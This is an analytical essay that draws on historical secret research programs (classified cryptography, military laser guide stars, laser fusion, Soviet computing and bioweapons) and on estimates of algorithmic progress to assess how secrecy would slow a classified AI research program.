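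In large-scale AI training, by contrast, several companies compete to build the strongest models, and universities and open-weight developers publish a great deal, so a new secret program would start out behind. If a government classified the leading companies' own work, its position would be more like GCHQ's, with few rivals, at least until outsiders or other countries caught up.

Having many mathematicians at one employer who could talk to each other also helped. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally work in closed communities large enough to provide criticism while keeping outsiders away. Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university, because people there would present half-finished ideas without caring who got the credit. He spent his career there and may view it favorably, but the argument makes sense, since researchers who can't publish have less reason to hoard ideas.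 A frontier lab that doesn't divide its staff into compartments can offer them the same conditions, as Los Alamos did, but it can't extend those conditions across the field, because the leading AI researchers work for several competing employers.

Many results in cryptography are easy to check without outside help. For example, anyone can confirm by hand that Cocks's decoding recovers the message. Security is harder to establish. In his January 1974 report, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson admitted that his first method was safe only as long as nobody found a good way to solve the interceptor's problem. Claims like that benefit from more critics. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a cipher in 1978 based on a problem that mathematicians believed to be hard, but Shamir showed in 1982 how to break it. A secret agency might have trusted the cipher for longer.

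AI research can be partly checked in the same way, since a team can test a change on its own computers, though sometimes at great expense. But confidence that a model has no serious hidden flaw, like confidence that a cipher is secure, depends partly on how many capable people have tried to find one.

Classified cryptography differs from AI research most in the tools it needed. Cocks could not take his work home, so he solved the problem in his head, and an air gap would not have slowed him down. Even this mathematical work was not completely isolated. Williamson drew on published textbooks and regretted that he lacked the background to follow an open paper on how hard certain calculations are. An AI team needs enormous numbers of processors, large datasets and software that outsiders keep improving, so it has to bring far more across an air gap.

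AI resembles cryptography in that a valuable insight can be very small. Cocks's note would fit on a page or two, and a good training technique may take only a few lines of code. A small group can keep such an insight secret, but rivals can also rediscover it without any leak, as Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group did. They did so two to six years after the secret work, when very few people worked in the field, and a secret AI program would have many more rivals.

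## Fields where secret and open research ran side by side

Cocks could solve his problem in his head, but most secret research needs equipment. In a few fields, outsiders were building similar equipment at the same time. The closest comparison is between US military researchers and astronomers, who both worked on removing atmospheric blur from telescope images. Comparisons are looser for laser fusion, Soviet computing and the Soviet biological weapons program because of money, ideology or the lack of an open rival.

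### Laser guide stars

Starlight reaches the top of the atmosphere as a flat wave. Pockets of warmer and cooler air delay some parts of the wave more than others, in a pattern that changes within milliseconds. According to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), a 10-meter telescope could in principle resolve detail about 50 times finer than the air allows, even at the best sites.

Adaptive optics removes much of this blur. The telescope is pointed so that it also captures light from a bright "guide star" near the object being studied. A sensor splits the guide star's light into many small beams and focuses each to a spot. If a spot is out of place, the air has tilted that part of the wave. Many times a second, a computer adjusts the shape of a thin, flexible mirror to cancel the distortion. The astronomer Horace Babcock suggested the idea in 1953, when nobody had the technology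 to build such a system.

Most objects have no bright star near enough. The astronomer Laird Thompson, in *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy* (1994), put the usable share of the sky at less than 0.1 percent for visible light. A laser can create an artificial star, because air molecules a few kilometers up scatter some of its beam back to the telescope. But light from such a low point spreads out as a cone and misses some of the turbulence that real starlight crosses. The resulting error grows as the telescope's diameter to the 5/3 power, so it roughly triples when the diameter doubles. A laser tuned to the yellow light of sodium does better on large telescopes because it lights up a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up, far above the turbulence that matters.

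The table compares the dates, which come from Physics Today, Thompson, and the Air Force historian Duffner (2008), in *Revolutionary Imaging*.

| Step | Secret US work | Open work |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a laser guide star | 1981 (low altitude), 1982 (sodium) | 1985 |
| First artificial star | 1983 | January 1987 |
| First measurement of distortion with one | 1983 | Not yet by May 1991 |
| First image corrected with one | August 1988 | Not yet by May 1991 |
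| Continuous correction | February 1989 | Not yet by May 1991 |

Julius Feinleib, of a Massachusetts optics company, made the 1981 proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The physicist William Happer proposed the sodium version in a report for Jason, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department. Some people at the 1982 Jason meeting regretted that they could not tell astronomers. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, published the idea independently in 1985. In Hawaii in 1987, Thompson and his colleague Chet Gardner unknowingly began to repeat the secret experiments. They made a sodium star, but it was too poorly focused for measuring distortion.

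The military researchers were therefore four years ahead with the idea and more than seven years ahead with the first measurement. Counting from each side's own starting point is fairer. The secret researchers took about two years to get from proposal to measurement, while the open researchers still had no measurement after nearly six. The secret researchers took about seven years to produce the first corrected image. The government released their work before the open researchers had had that long, so nobody can say whether the open researchers would have been slower at this step.

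Money explains much of the difference. Parenti writes in *Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* that the Defense Department paid for virtually all research on high-performance adaptive optics because the hardware was so expensive. Thompson had no funding for two of the years in question. Because the secret program had more money than the open field, its lead is weak evidence about whether it would have moved faster without secrecy.

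The astronomers lacked money partly because of secrecy. In the historian Patrick McCray's *Interview of Robert Fugate* (2000), Fugate, who led the Air Force experiments in New Mexico, recalls that the National Science Foundation hesitated to fund adaptive optics because most of its reviewers believed it could not work. Fugate's group knew that it worked, and briefed the foundation's program director a couple of years before the public announcement.

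On May 27, 1991, Fugate told nearly 400 people at an astronomy meeting in Seattle that laser guide stars worked, and showed them the images. Three years later, Thompson wrote that astronomers could now expect such systems five to ten years sooner than they had planned. He was well placed to judge because his own design closely resembled the Air Force's, but this was a forecast, and it was about astronomers who had been kept out of the secret work. They received equipment and advice as well as information, and began using the Air Force's telescope in 1991, so the release helped them more than a journal paper would have.

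The physicist Freeman Dyson concluded from his experience with adaptive optics that classification "stops progress both inside and outside" the secret program. In Web of Stories' *Adaptive optics and the problems of classification*, an interview recorded in 1998, he recalls working out the theory for Jason while the subject was still open. The military then classified it. By his account, astronomers gave up because they could not compete with military budgets, and the military researchers did nothing interesting because they only wanted a working system.

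The dates contradict Dyson's claim that the secret program stagnated for roughly ten years. Feinleib and Happer proposed laser guide stars within the program during that period, in 1981 and 1982, and their colleagues made them work before it ended. Dyson's explanation for the astronomers is also incomplete. Thompson says that many of them knew about the military's program in the early 1980s but thought the technique impractical for astronomy, mainly because the sky has too few bright stars. The secret researchers had just solved that problem with laser guide stars.

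Dyson also said, in Web of Stories' *Claire Max and adaptive optics*, that the physicist Claire Max persuaded the Air Force it would get nowhere unless outsiders looked at the work. If so, the people running the program had come to believe that secrecy was holding it back, which would be strong evidence that it was. But Physics Today's report from the time gives different reasons for releasing the work. The secret researchers knew that outsiders were about to repeat much of it at public expense, the Cold War was ending, and the government had canceled the ground-based laser weapon that needed adaptive optics.

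Recollections are unreliable here too. Dyson credits Max with inventing the laser guide star, but Max, in UC Santa Cruz Magazine's *Claire Max laser focused* (2021), traces the sodium version to Jason's reports. She remembers that no astronomer had picked up the idea when she and a colleague decided to try it after the release. But Thompson and Gardner had made a sodium star in 1987, and a group at the University of Chicago made a better one in June 1991.

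There is only modest evidence left that secrecy hurt the classified program itself. Fugate told The Independent that before 1991 he had been speaking to "such a small audience", so he probably missed some useful criticism. By early 1992, ten years after Happer proposed the sodium star, nobody had achieved continuous correction with one. But the main obstacle was building a suitable laser, and it is not clear that astronomers could have helped much with that.

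### Laser fusion

In laser fusion, powerful lasers crush a tiny pellet of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel, so American officials treated much of the research as weapons information. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (July 27, 1970) classified the use of lasers to implode material to high compression. The rule covered theoretical calculations as well as experiments.

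The restrictions loosened over the years but did not disappear. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had the most powerful fusion laser, reported their progress in general terms and kept important parts of their experiments and computer models secret. In December 1993, the Department of Energy decided to release some of this information. *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reported that researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere were finally getting a more detailed look.

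Three official reviews could have assessed the harm done by the secrecy. The White House science adviser requested one of them in December 1984, and Happer, the inventor of the sodium star, chaired it. The terms of reference in the National Academy of Sciences report on that review cover the program's accomplishments, management, goals and priorities, but do not mention harm from classification. Happer told Physics Today in 1986 that nobody yet knew whether a laser could ignite a pellet.

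The Department of Energy described its *Classification Policy Study* (1993) as the first fundamental review of its policy on nuclear weapons information in more than 45 years. The National Academies then reviewed the department's classification and came closest to answering whether secrecy slows research. They held that secrecy in some areas is "inimical to scientific and technical progress" because nobody can predict where a valuable idea will come from. This is Polanyi's argument applied to the whole department, not an estimate of secrecy's effect on laser fusion research.

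Later events suggest that secrecy was not the main constraint on Livermore, since rapid success did not follow after 1993. Livermore first got more fusion energy out of a pellet than the laser had put in only in December 2022, with a much larger laser. Openness may still have brought that date forward, and it surely saved the foreign laboratories some effort. But when a field is waiting for a bigger machine, secrecy can greatly restrict discussion without causing much delay. The same could be true of an AI program that is short of processors.

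### Soviet computing

In the early 1950s, the Soviet press condemned computers as a capitalist fantasy while the Soviet military secretly developed them. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* describes newspapers ridiculing American hopes for military robots while Soviet officers feared being left behind. The historian Slava Gerovitch argues in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* that military and ideological pressures together shaped the field. Some scientists tried to satisfy both. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* recounts that they published attacks on cybernetics, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's theory of control and communication, while praising their own research, which used the same principles.

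Under these conditions, both secrecy and ideology would have slowed the spread of methods. Engineers outside the military projects could not learn from machines they had never heard of, and civilian scientists who publicly asked for a computer risked associating themselves with a condemned doctrine. An open military program would have removed the secrecy but not the ideological risk.

The ideological obstacle did not last. Gerovitch (2008) writes that the popular press came to call computers "machines of communism", and Western observers became alarmed that cybernetics would give the Soviet economy an advantage. But computers stayed scarce. A census in January 1970 counted 5,500 in the Soviet Union, against 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Soviet factories built only about 350 of the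 BESM-6, one of the country's best designs, over twenty years.

It is hard to blame secrecy for that. The engineers had a good design, but the factories could not produce enough machines. The BESM-6 went mainly to rich laboratories and military bases, but an army can get the first machines whether or not it keeps them secret. Secrecy probably did slow the spread of methods in the early 1950s, but by 1970 shortages seem to explain the gap much better. Historians cannot use a single release date to separate the two effects, as they can with guide stars.

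### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union also ran a large secret program to develop biological weapons. The Ministry of Defense had its own laboratories and supervised a second network, Biopreparat, whose institutes appeared to be civilian. The program has no open counterpart, since nobody develops such weapons publicly. It is still relevant to secrecy within a program, because its many sites needed one another's skills.

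Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, used the former Soviet and American programs to challenge the belief that bioweapons knowledge is easy to transfer. She found that success depended on intangible factors, such as how a program organized its people, as well as on having the right information and experts. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough, because workers had gained crucial skills through experience.

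If that is right, compartmentalization does more damage than it appears to. Officials can send a written procedure from one secret site to another and still forbid the two staffs to meet. The second site then lacks the tacit knowledge, like the laboratories Collins studied that tried to build a laser from journal articles. Its staff must rediscover by trial and error what their colleagues could have shown them in a few weeks.

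However, the barrier between sites was incomplete. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* reports that the military and Biopreparat systems shared some technologies and personnel. If documents don't convey a skill, the obvious remedy is to move the people who have it, and compartmentalization does less harm to a program that can do this. It would be very useful to know how often Soviet managers allowed such moves and how long they usually waited.

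The surviving evidence can't settle that. Russia has never opened the archives and has made it a crime to reveal information about the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that two leading historians, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, managed to interview only about a dozen of its scientists in roughly a decade. Those who agreed to talk may not be typical. The program is also better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in AI, because living organisms are much harder to transfer between laboratories than code is.

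### The 1970 task force on secrecy

The Pentagon once asked a group of senior scientists whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed its harms. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the group, which included Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb. Most members had spent years inside classified programs and had little reason to be naive about the Soviet Union. The Defense Science Board (1970) published their conclusions in July of that year. The group thought the Pentagon could benefit from cutting the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent.

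The task force wanted officials to leave research and early development open as a rule, and to classify mainly detailed designs and production methods. Officials would have to weigh what secrecy denied to an enemy against how much faster American work might go without it, and they would have to put an expiry date on every classified document. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital.

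To show that openness speeds research, the task force compared three fields:

- Microwave electronics and computing. The government released its wartime research in 1946, and the American lead then grew greatly.
- Nuclear reactors. Peaceful development sped up remarkably after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s.
- Transistors. The research was essentially open from the start, and the task force doubted that it would have gone as well in secret.

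The task force gave no data for any of these three examples. The first two are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed at the same time. Peace returned scientists to universities and created civilian markets for electronics, and in the 1950s the government was promoting civilian nuclear power as well as declassifying it. Gross's finding that ideas from secret patents spread only after the mass release of 1945 fits the first example, but it is about how ideas spread, not how fast the people who already had them worked. The transistor example has no secret period to compare with. All three are plausible, but I would not expect them to change a skeptic's mind.

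The task force thought special access rules were likely to seriously impede difficult technical work because they keep out too many competent people. It concluded that officials should never have applied the rules to Eighth Card, the one special access program it examined. Such rules had been workable in the Second World War, when most of the best scientists were doing classified work and a program could find a wide range of talent with clearances. By 1970, most of the best scientists had little to do with the military.

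The task force also heard that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to attract the best people, and blamed this partly on their isolation from other scientists. One member predicted that if this continued for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. The Vietnam War had made military work unpopular on campuses, so secrecy was surely not the only cause. The prediction looks too gloomy for at least one field, since the Air Force and its contractors did excellent work on laser guide stars in the 1980s.

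Guide stars and ciphers also offer a rough test of the five-year guess. Outsiders rediscovered the basic idea of guide stars after four years, which is close. But the experimental details still surprised most of the Seattle audience after almost a decade, and the IBM team's attack on ciphers stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. The task force was worried about foreign intelligence services, however, and they may have known much sooner.

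### Which cases become public

These four cases are a small, nonrandom sample. Historians can study a secret program only if a government releases the records or the participants talk. The Defense Department released its guide-star research when outsiders were about to repeat it and the weapon it served had been canceled. A government has much less reason to release work that still gives it a long lead. The sample therefore probably overrepresents fields in which outsiders had nearly caught up, which would make secret research look less successful than it is.

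Secrecy can also hide failures. Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* describes an underground test of Excalibur, an X-ray laser, that Livermore carried out in December 1983. Excalibur never became a weapon, and it is well known largely because it was part of a public argument about missile defense. A quieter project could fail without outsiders hearing of it. When the Department of Energy opened its records in December 1993, it disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret. A disappointing laboratory program would have been easier to hide than those explosions.

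Public accounts of secret research can be incomplete even after a deliberate release. After Physics Today reported on the guide-star work, a researcher in San Diego pointed out in a letter to the magazine, printed under the heading *Adaptive Optics*, that the article had covered only two of the three experiments the Defense Department had sponsored. His own group had carried out the third in 1989 and 1990. A careful journalist had missed it even though the successful work was declassified and its participants were free to talk.

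## What deep learning research depends on

None of the historical programs did deep learning, so their records cannot show how much of a modern AI project would be affected by secrecy. Researchers have since measured where progress in AI comes from. A government can buy some of the inputs and isolate them, but others are ideas and habits that people learn from one another.

### Compute and data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress, and estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Compute seems to be the most important of these at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of language models, found that frontier compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made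 that compute only 7.5 times as effective.

Processors run just as fast on secret work as on open work. A government with enough money can buy the same machines as a company, although it needs accredited buildings to run classified work on them. If compute contributes much more than shared methods, a well-funded secret program could lose contact with other researchers and still have most of what drives progress at the frontier.

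Data is a more mixed case. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of what people call better algorithms is really better training data, though he thought new network designs and training methods were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han tested a version of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 they would have reached if the two gains had multiplied.

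Those figures may not hold for large models, which can learn from messy text that would overwhelm a small one. All the recipes and text in the experiment were public, so a secret program could have copied them onto its own network after a security check.

A secret program would have a harder time getting custom data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars. Some of that pays for practice environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. A supplier can presumably design better environments if it knows what the model gets wrong. A secret program would have to get clearances for the supplier's staff or tell them less.

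### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarizes the result as a halving of the compute requirement every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year (with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3), which people normally round to three.

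The threefold figure is now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since put much more work into post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a newer estimate with Epoch AI's data. They combined 38 tests into a single capability score C for each of 179 models, and assumed that

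C = k log F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about sixfold.

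The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives a fourfold gain and another a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 models behaved so differently. Their full range is 1 to 50.

Estimates of catch-up algorithmic progress are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each capability level and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold per year for the median level and about 60-fold per year in a weighted average.

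Followers can move faster than leaders because they know a capability is possible. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
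| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3×, or 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms of their time | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 30,000× for single capability levels |

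Part of the spread comes from sparse data. Labs often don't disclose how much compute they used, so some trend lines are based on two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic said the enormous range across capability levels suggested that the method was unreliable. The author replied that he didn't trust the exact number either, and that overall he expected 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Both then made forecasts for a particular model and thought a saving of about 13-fold was quite likely.

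Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be biased. Parker Whitfill explains in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that they come out too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. Agreement between estimates may also be a coincidence. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, three figures of three- to fourfold a year measure different things, since two concern training and one concerns the cost of running finished models.

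Which estimate is relevant to a secret program depends on whether the program is trying to catch up or to lead. A program that is catching up can use catch-up rates to estimate the resources it would need to copy what others have achieved. These rates are of little use to a program that wants to lead, because it has no stronger model to distill.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they would have gotten by multiplying the separate gains. Adding rough figures for improvements they had not tested brought the total factor to about 76. The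 older estimate implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Scale seems to explain most of the gap. The team compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes a larger training run. If the trend continues to training runs of 2023's size, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. That switch and a correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining improvements combine to a factor of only 2.6 over the whole period, or about 9 percent a year.

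These results rest on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also offers another possible explanation for the results, that researchers found ideas suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for and found different ideas.

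If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a secret program can miss most small improvements without losing much. Researchers published both big changes, and either one can be explained in a few pages.

An unnoticed research mistake could waste a lot of compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger, rather than to train them on more data. Their experiments had been too small, and they had left some of the models' parameters out of the count. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at a rival company, showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. A secret team that made a similar mistake in unpublished research would have no rival to correct it, and might go on using nearly four times as much compute as necessary.

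Dependence on scale also makes new ideas harder to judge. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues point out that a valuable idea could also look useless in a small test. A secret program with too little compute would therefore struggle to tell which published ideas were worth adopting, even if it could read all of them.

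### Software, turnaround and people

Estimates of compute savings leave out much of what a team gains from shared software. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a way to run one of the transformer's central steps that saves time and energy without reducing the number of calculations. A team using last year's software could have the same algorithms as its rivals and still wait longer for results. An air gap could easily cause this kind of delay, and none of the figures in the table would show it.

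Much of the remaining skill lies in choosing settings. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale one older training method to larger batches of data, and they admit that better settings might shrink some of the gaps they measured. They note that the field took years to work out how best to scale transformers. Knowing which settings work resembles the tacit knowledge in Collins's laser laboratories, although a team can search for good settings by running more experiments.

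*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, describes insights as scattered across developers' hard drives, documents, chat messages and memories. Because an insight can leak in a casual conversation, the study makes compartmentalization the central principle for protecting it. This is a problem for a director who wants fast research, because colleagues who could use the insight learn about it in the same conversations. Slow clearances also become more harmful, since a program that waits eight months for an engineer has to wait just as long for what she knows.

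### Two worked examples

Suppose a secret program learns every new insight six months late but is otherwise identical to an open rival. If insights make training three times as efficient each year, the program needs about 1.7 times as much compute (the square root of 3) to match its rival. If they make training six times as efficient each year, it needs about 2.4 times as much (the square root of 6). Compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so it takes roughly four months to grow by a factor of 1.7 and between six and seven months to grow by a factor of 2.4.

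This calculation assumes that insights arrive steadily, that they all work at the program's scale, and that the program discovers none of them itself. It also counts the whole measured gain as insight, though some of it comes from public data that anyone can copy. If the program already knows the big ideas and is late only with improvements that do not depend on scale, the 9 percent rate applies, and a six-month delay means it needs about 4 percent more compute.

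The six-month delay is also an assumption. A cleared researcher can read a public paper the day it appears, so a delay that long would have to come from methods labs don't publish, or from the difficulty of making a published method work without help.

The second example concerns the program's own experiments. Suppose that security rules double the time needed for 30 percent of each experiment cycle, such as moving software, obtaining data and discussing results. The full cycle then takes 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3 times as long. In a year the team completes what an open team would complete in a little over nine months, so it falls behind by about 2.8 months. After slightly more than two years it is six months behind and needs the extra compute from the first calculation to catch up.

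The 30 percent and the doubling are illustrative, since there are few public figures on how labs divide their time. The calculation assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends, that each cycle contributes equally, and that all progress comes from the team's own work. If the team has other experiments to run while it waits for an approval, it falls behind less. If 80 percent of its progress comes from outside methods that arrive on time, the slowdown affects only the other 20 percent, and the team falls behind by about half a month a year.

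### How fast methods spread

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a recent test of how long a lab can keep a new method secret. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained the model, so other groups could study and repeat the work in 2025. By comparison, open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model.

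OpenAI probably helped its rivals by making o1-preview public, because anyone could use it and see that step-by-step reasoning worked. A classified program that revealed neither its method nor its results would give outsiders much less information, so its lead could last longer than OpenAI's did. GCHQ kept the existence of its encryption methods secret, and outsiders took two to six years to rediscover them.

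Some know-how does stay within companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and concludes that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers what would happen if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves. Developers with less compute could then catch up much more slowly, but they would still catch up eventually if the field shared at least some progress.

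Rivals that don't publish would hurt a secret program in the same way, and the 61-fold differences suggest that some of the most useful research already goes unpublished.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A program that cannot learn how the best models work can still download a good one. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test:

| Source | Test | Open-weight lag |
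|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month average corresponds to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and is slightly longer than the three months it reported earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggested that open models were catching up on cyber tasks, where they had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the longer end of UK AISI's range. A single strong release can shift all of these numbers.

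The true gap may also be larger. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release, was well below the latest frontier models.

An open-weight model spares a secret program the most expensive training and gives it the benefit of every insight that went into the model, including those the developer never explained. The program can also use the model to train smaller ones. But the program does not learn how to build the next model, and a model that has lagged by seven months on cyber tasks may be a poor starting point for a program that needs the world's best cyber capabilities.

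Open-weight models also limit how far behind a program can fall. In the second worked example, the secret team lost 2.8 months a year. If it started level with the closed frontier, it would be four months behind after about 17 months. From then on, it would do better to discard its own model and adapt the newest open one. The lag would stop growing as long as developers kept releasing strong models and the program could bring them across the air gap quickly. The program would also have to trust those models, and a US agency may worry about hidden flaws because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make several of the strongest, are all Chinese.

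### When AI systems do the research

The calculations so far assume that people do the research, but AI systems may take over much of it. Better systems could then do better research, which would produce even better systems. According to Epoch AI, this loop speeds up if doubling all the research effort spent so far more than doubles the efficiency of training, and otherwise it dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The essay's author leans against expecting a dramatic acceleration but sees plenty of room for disagreement.

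Even without a dramatic acceleration, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could make a secret program less dependent on outside colleagues. A program can run thousands of copies of a model on its own network without waiting months for clearances or dealing with researchers' desire to publish. The agents could check code, repeat experiments with suspicious results and try many settings. Patel and Han relay a suggestion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find better training data by testing different choices. This work would replace some of the criticism and tacit knowledge that secrecy cuts off. However, copies of the same model may share the same blind spots, and a strictly compartmentalized program would have to stop its agents from carrying information between compartments.

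Access to the best models would matter more. Suppose that a frontier lab's newest model doubles the speed of its research, while the older model on the secret network speeds up the program's research by only half. Even if its security rules delayed nothing else, the program would fall behind by three months a year, slightly more than in the example with slower experiment cycles.

Faster research also makes the remaining security delays matter more. In the second worked example, security did not affect 70 percent of the cycle. If agents halve the time for that part in both programs, the open cycle falls from 100 units to 65, and the secret one from 130 to 95. The secret cycle then takes 1.46 times as long as the open one, up from 1.3, under the same security rules. A program could avoid this by letting agents handle some of the transfers and approvals, if its security officers agreed.

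A shortage of compute may limit how much secrecy slows research. Epoch AI argues that if most algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, even a very fast team of automated researchers will have to wait for more processors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data bottlenecks would also slow an AI-driven acceleration, but not stop it. When open and secret programs are both waiting for the same scarce input, a few extra days of security procedures may delay the secret one very little.

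## Growing secrecy at commercial AI labs

A secret AI program that uses open research depends on the leading companies continuing to publish it. These companies now disclose much less about how they train their best models, and some also restrict what their employees may tell one another. They do much the same research that a secret program would, so their experience is fairly direct evidence about how secrecy affects deep learning research, though it is easy to misread.

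### From publishing methods to withholding them

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It made an early exception in 2019 by releasing the language model GPT-2 in stages. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement and now runs Anthropic, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI was worried about misuse and called the decision an experiment.

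*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* dates OpenAI's secrecy about training to GPT-3, in 2020. That seems too early. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, but its paper gave the model's size, training data mix and compute. The clearer break came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which left out the size, hardware, compute, dataset and training method. OpenAI now gave competition as an official reason for secrecy, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

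Meta was more open for a while. Less than three weeks before the GPT-4 report, it announced its first Llama model, shared the code and training details, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Later Llama models were open-weight. But Meta launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing the weights. It did release the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August.

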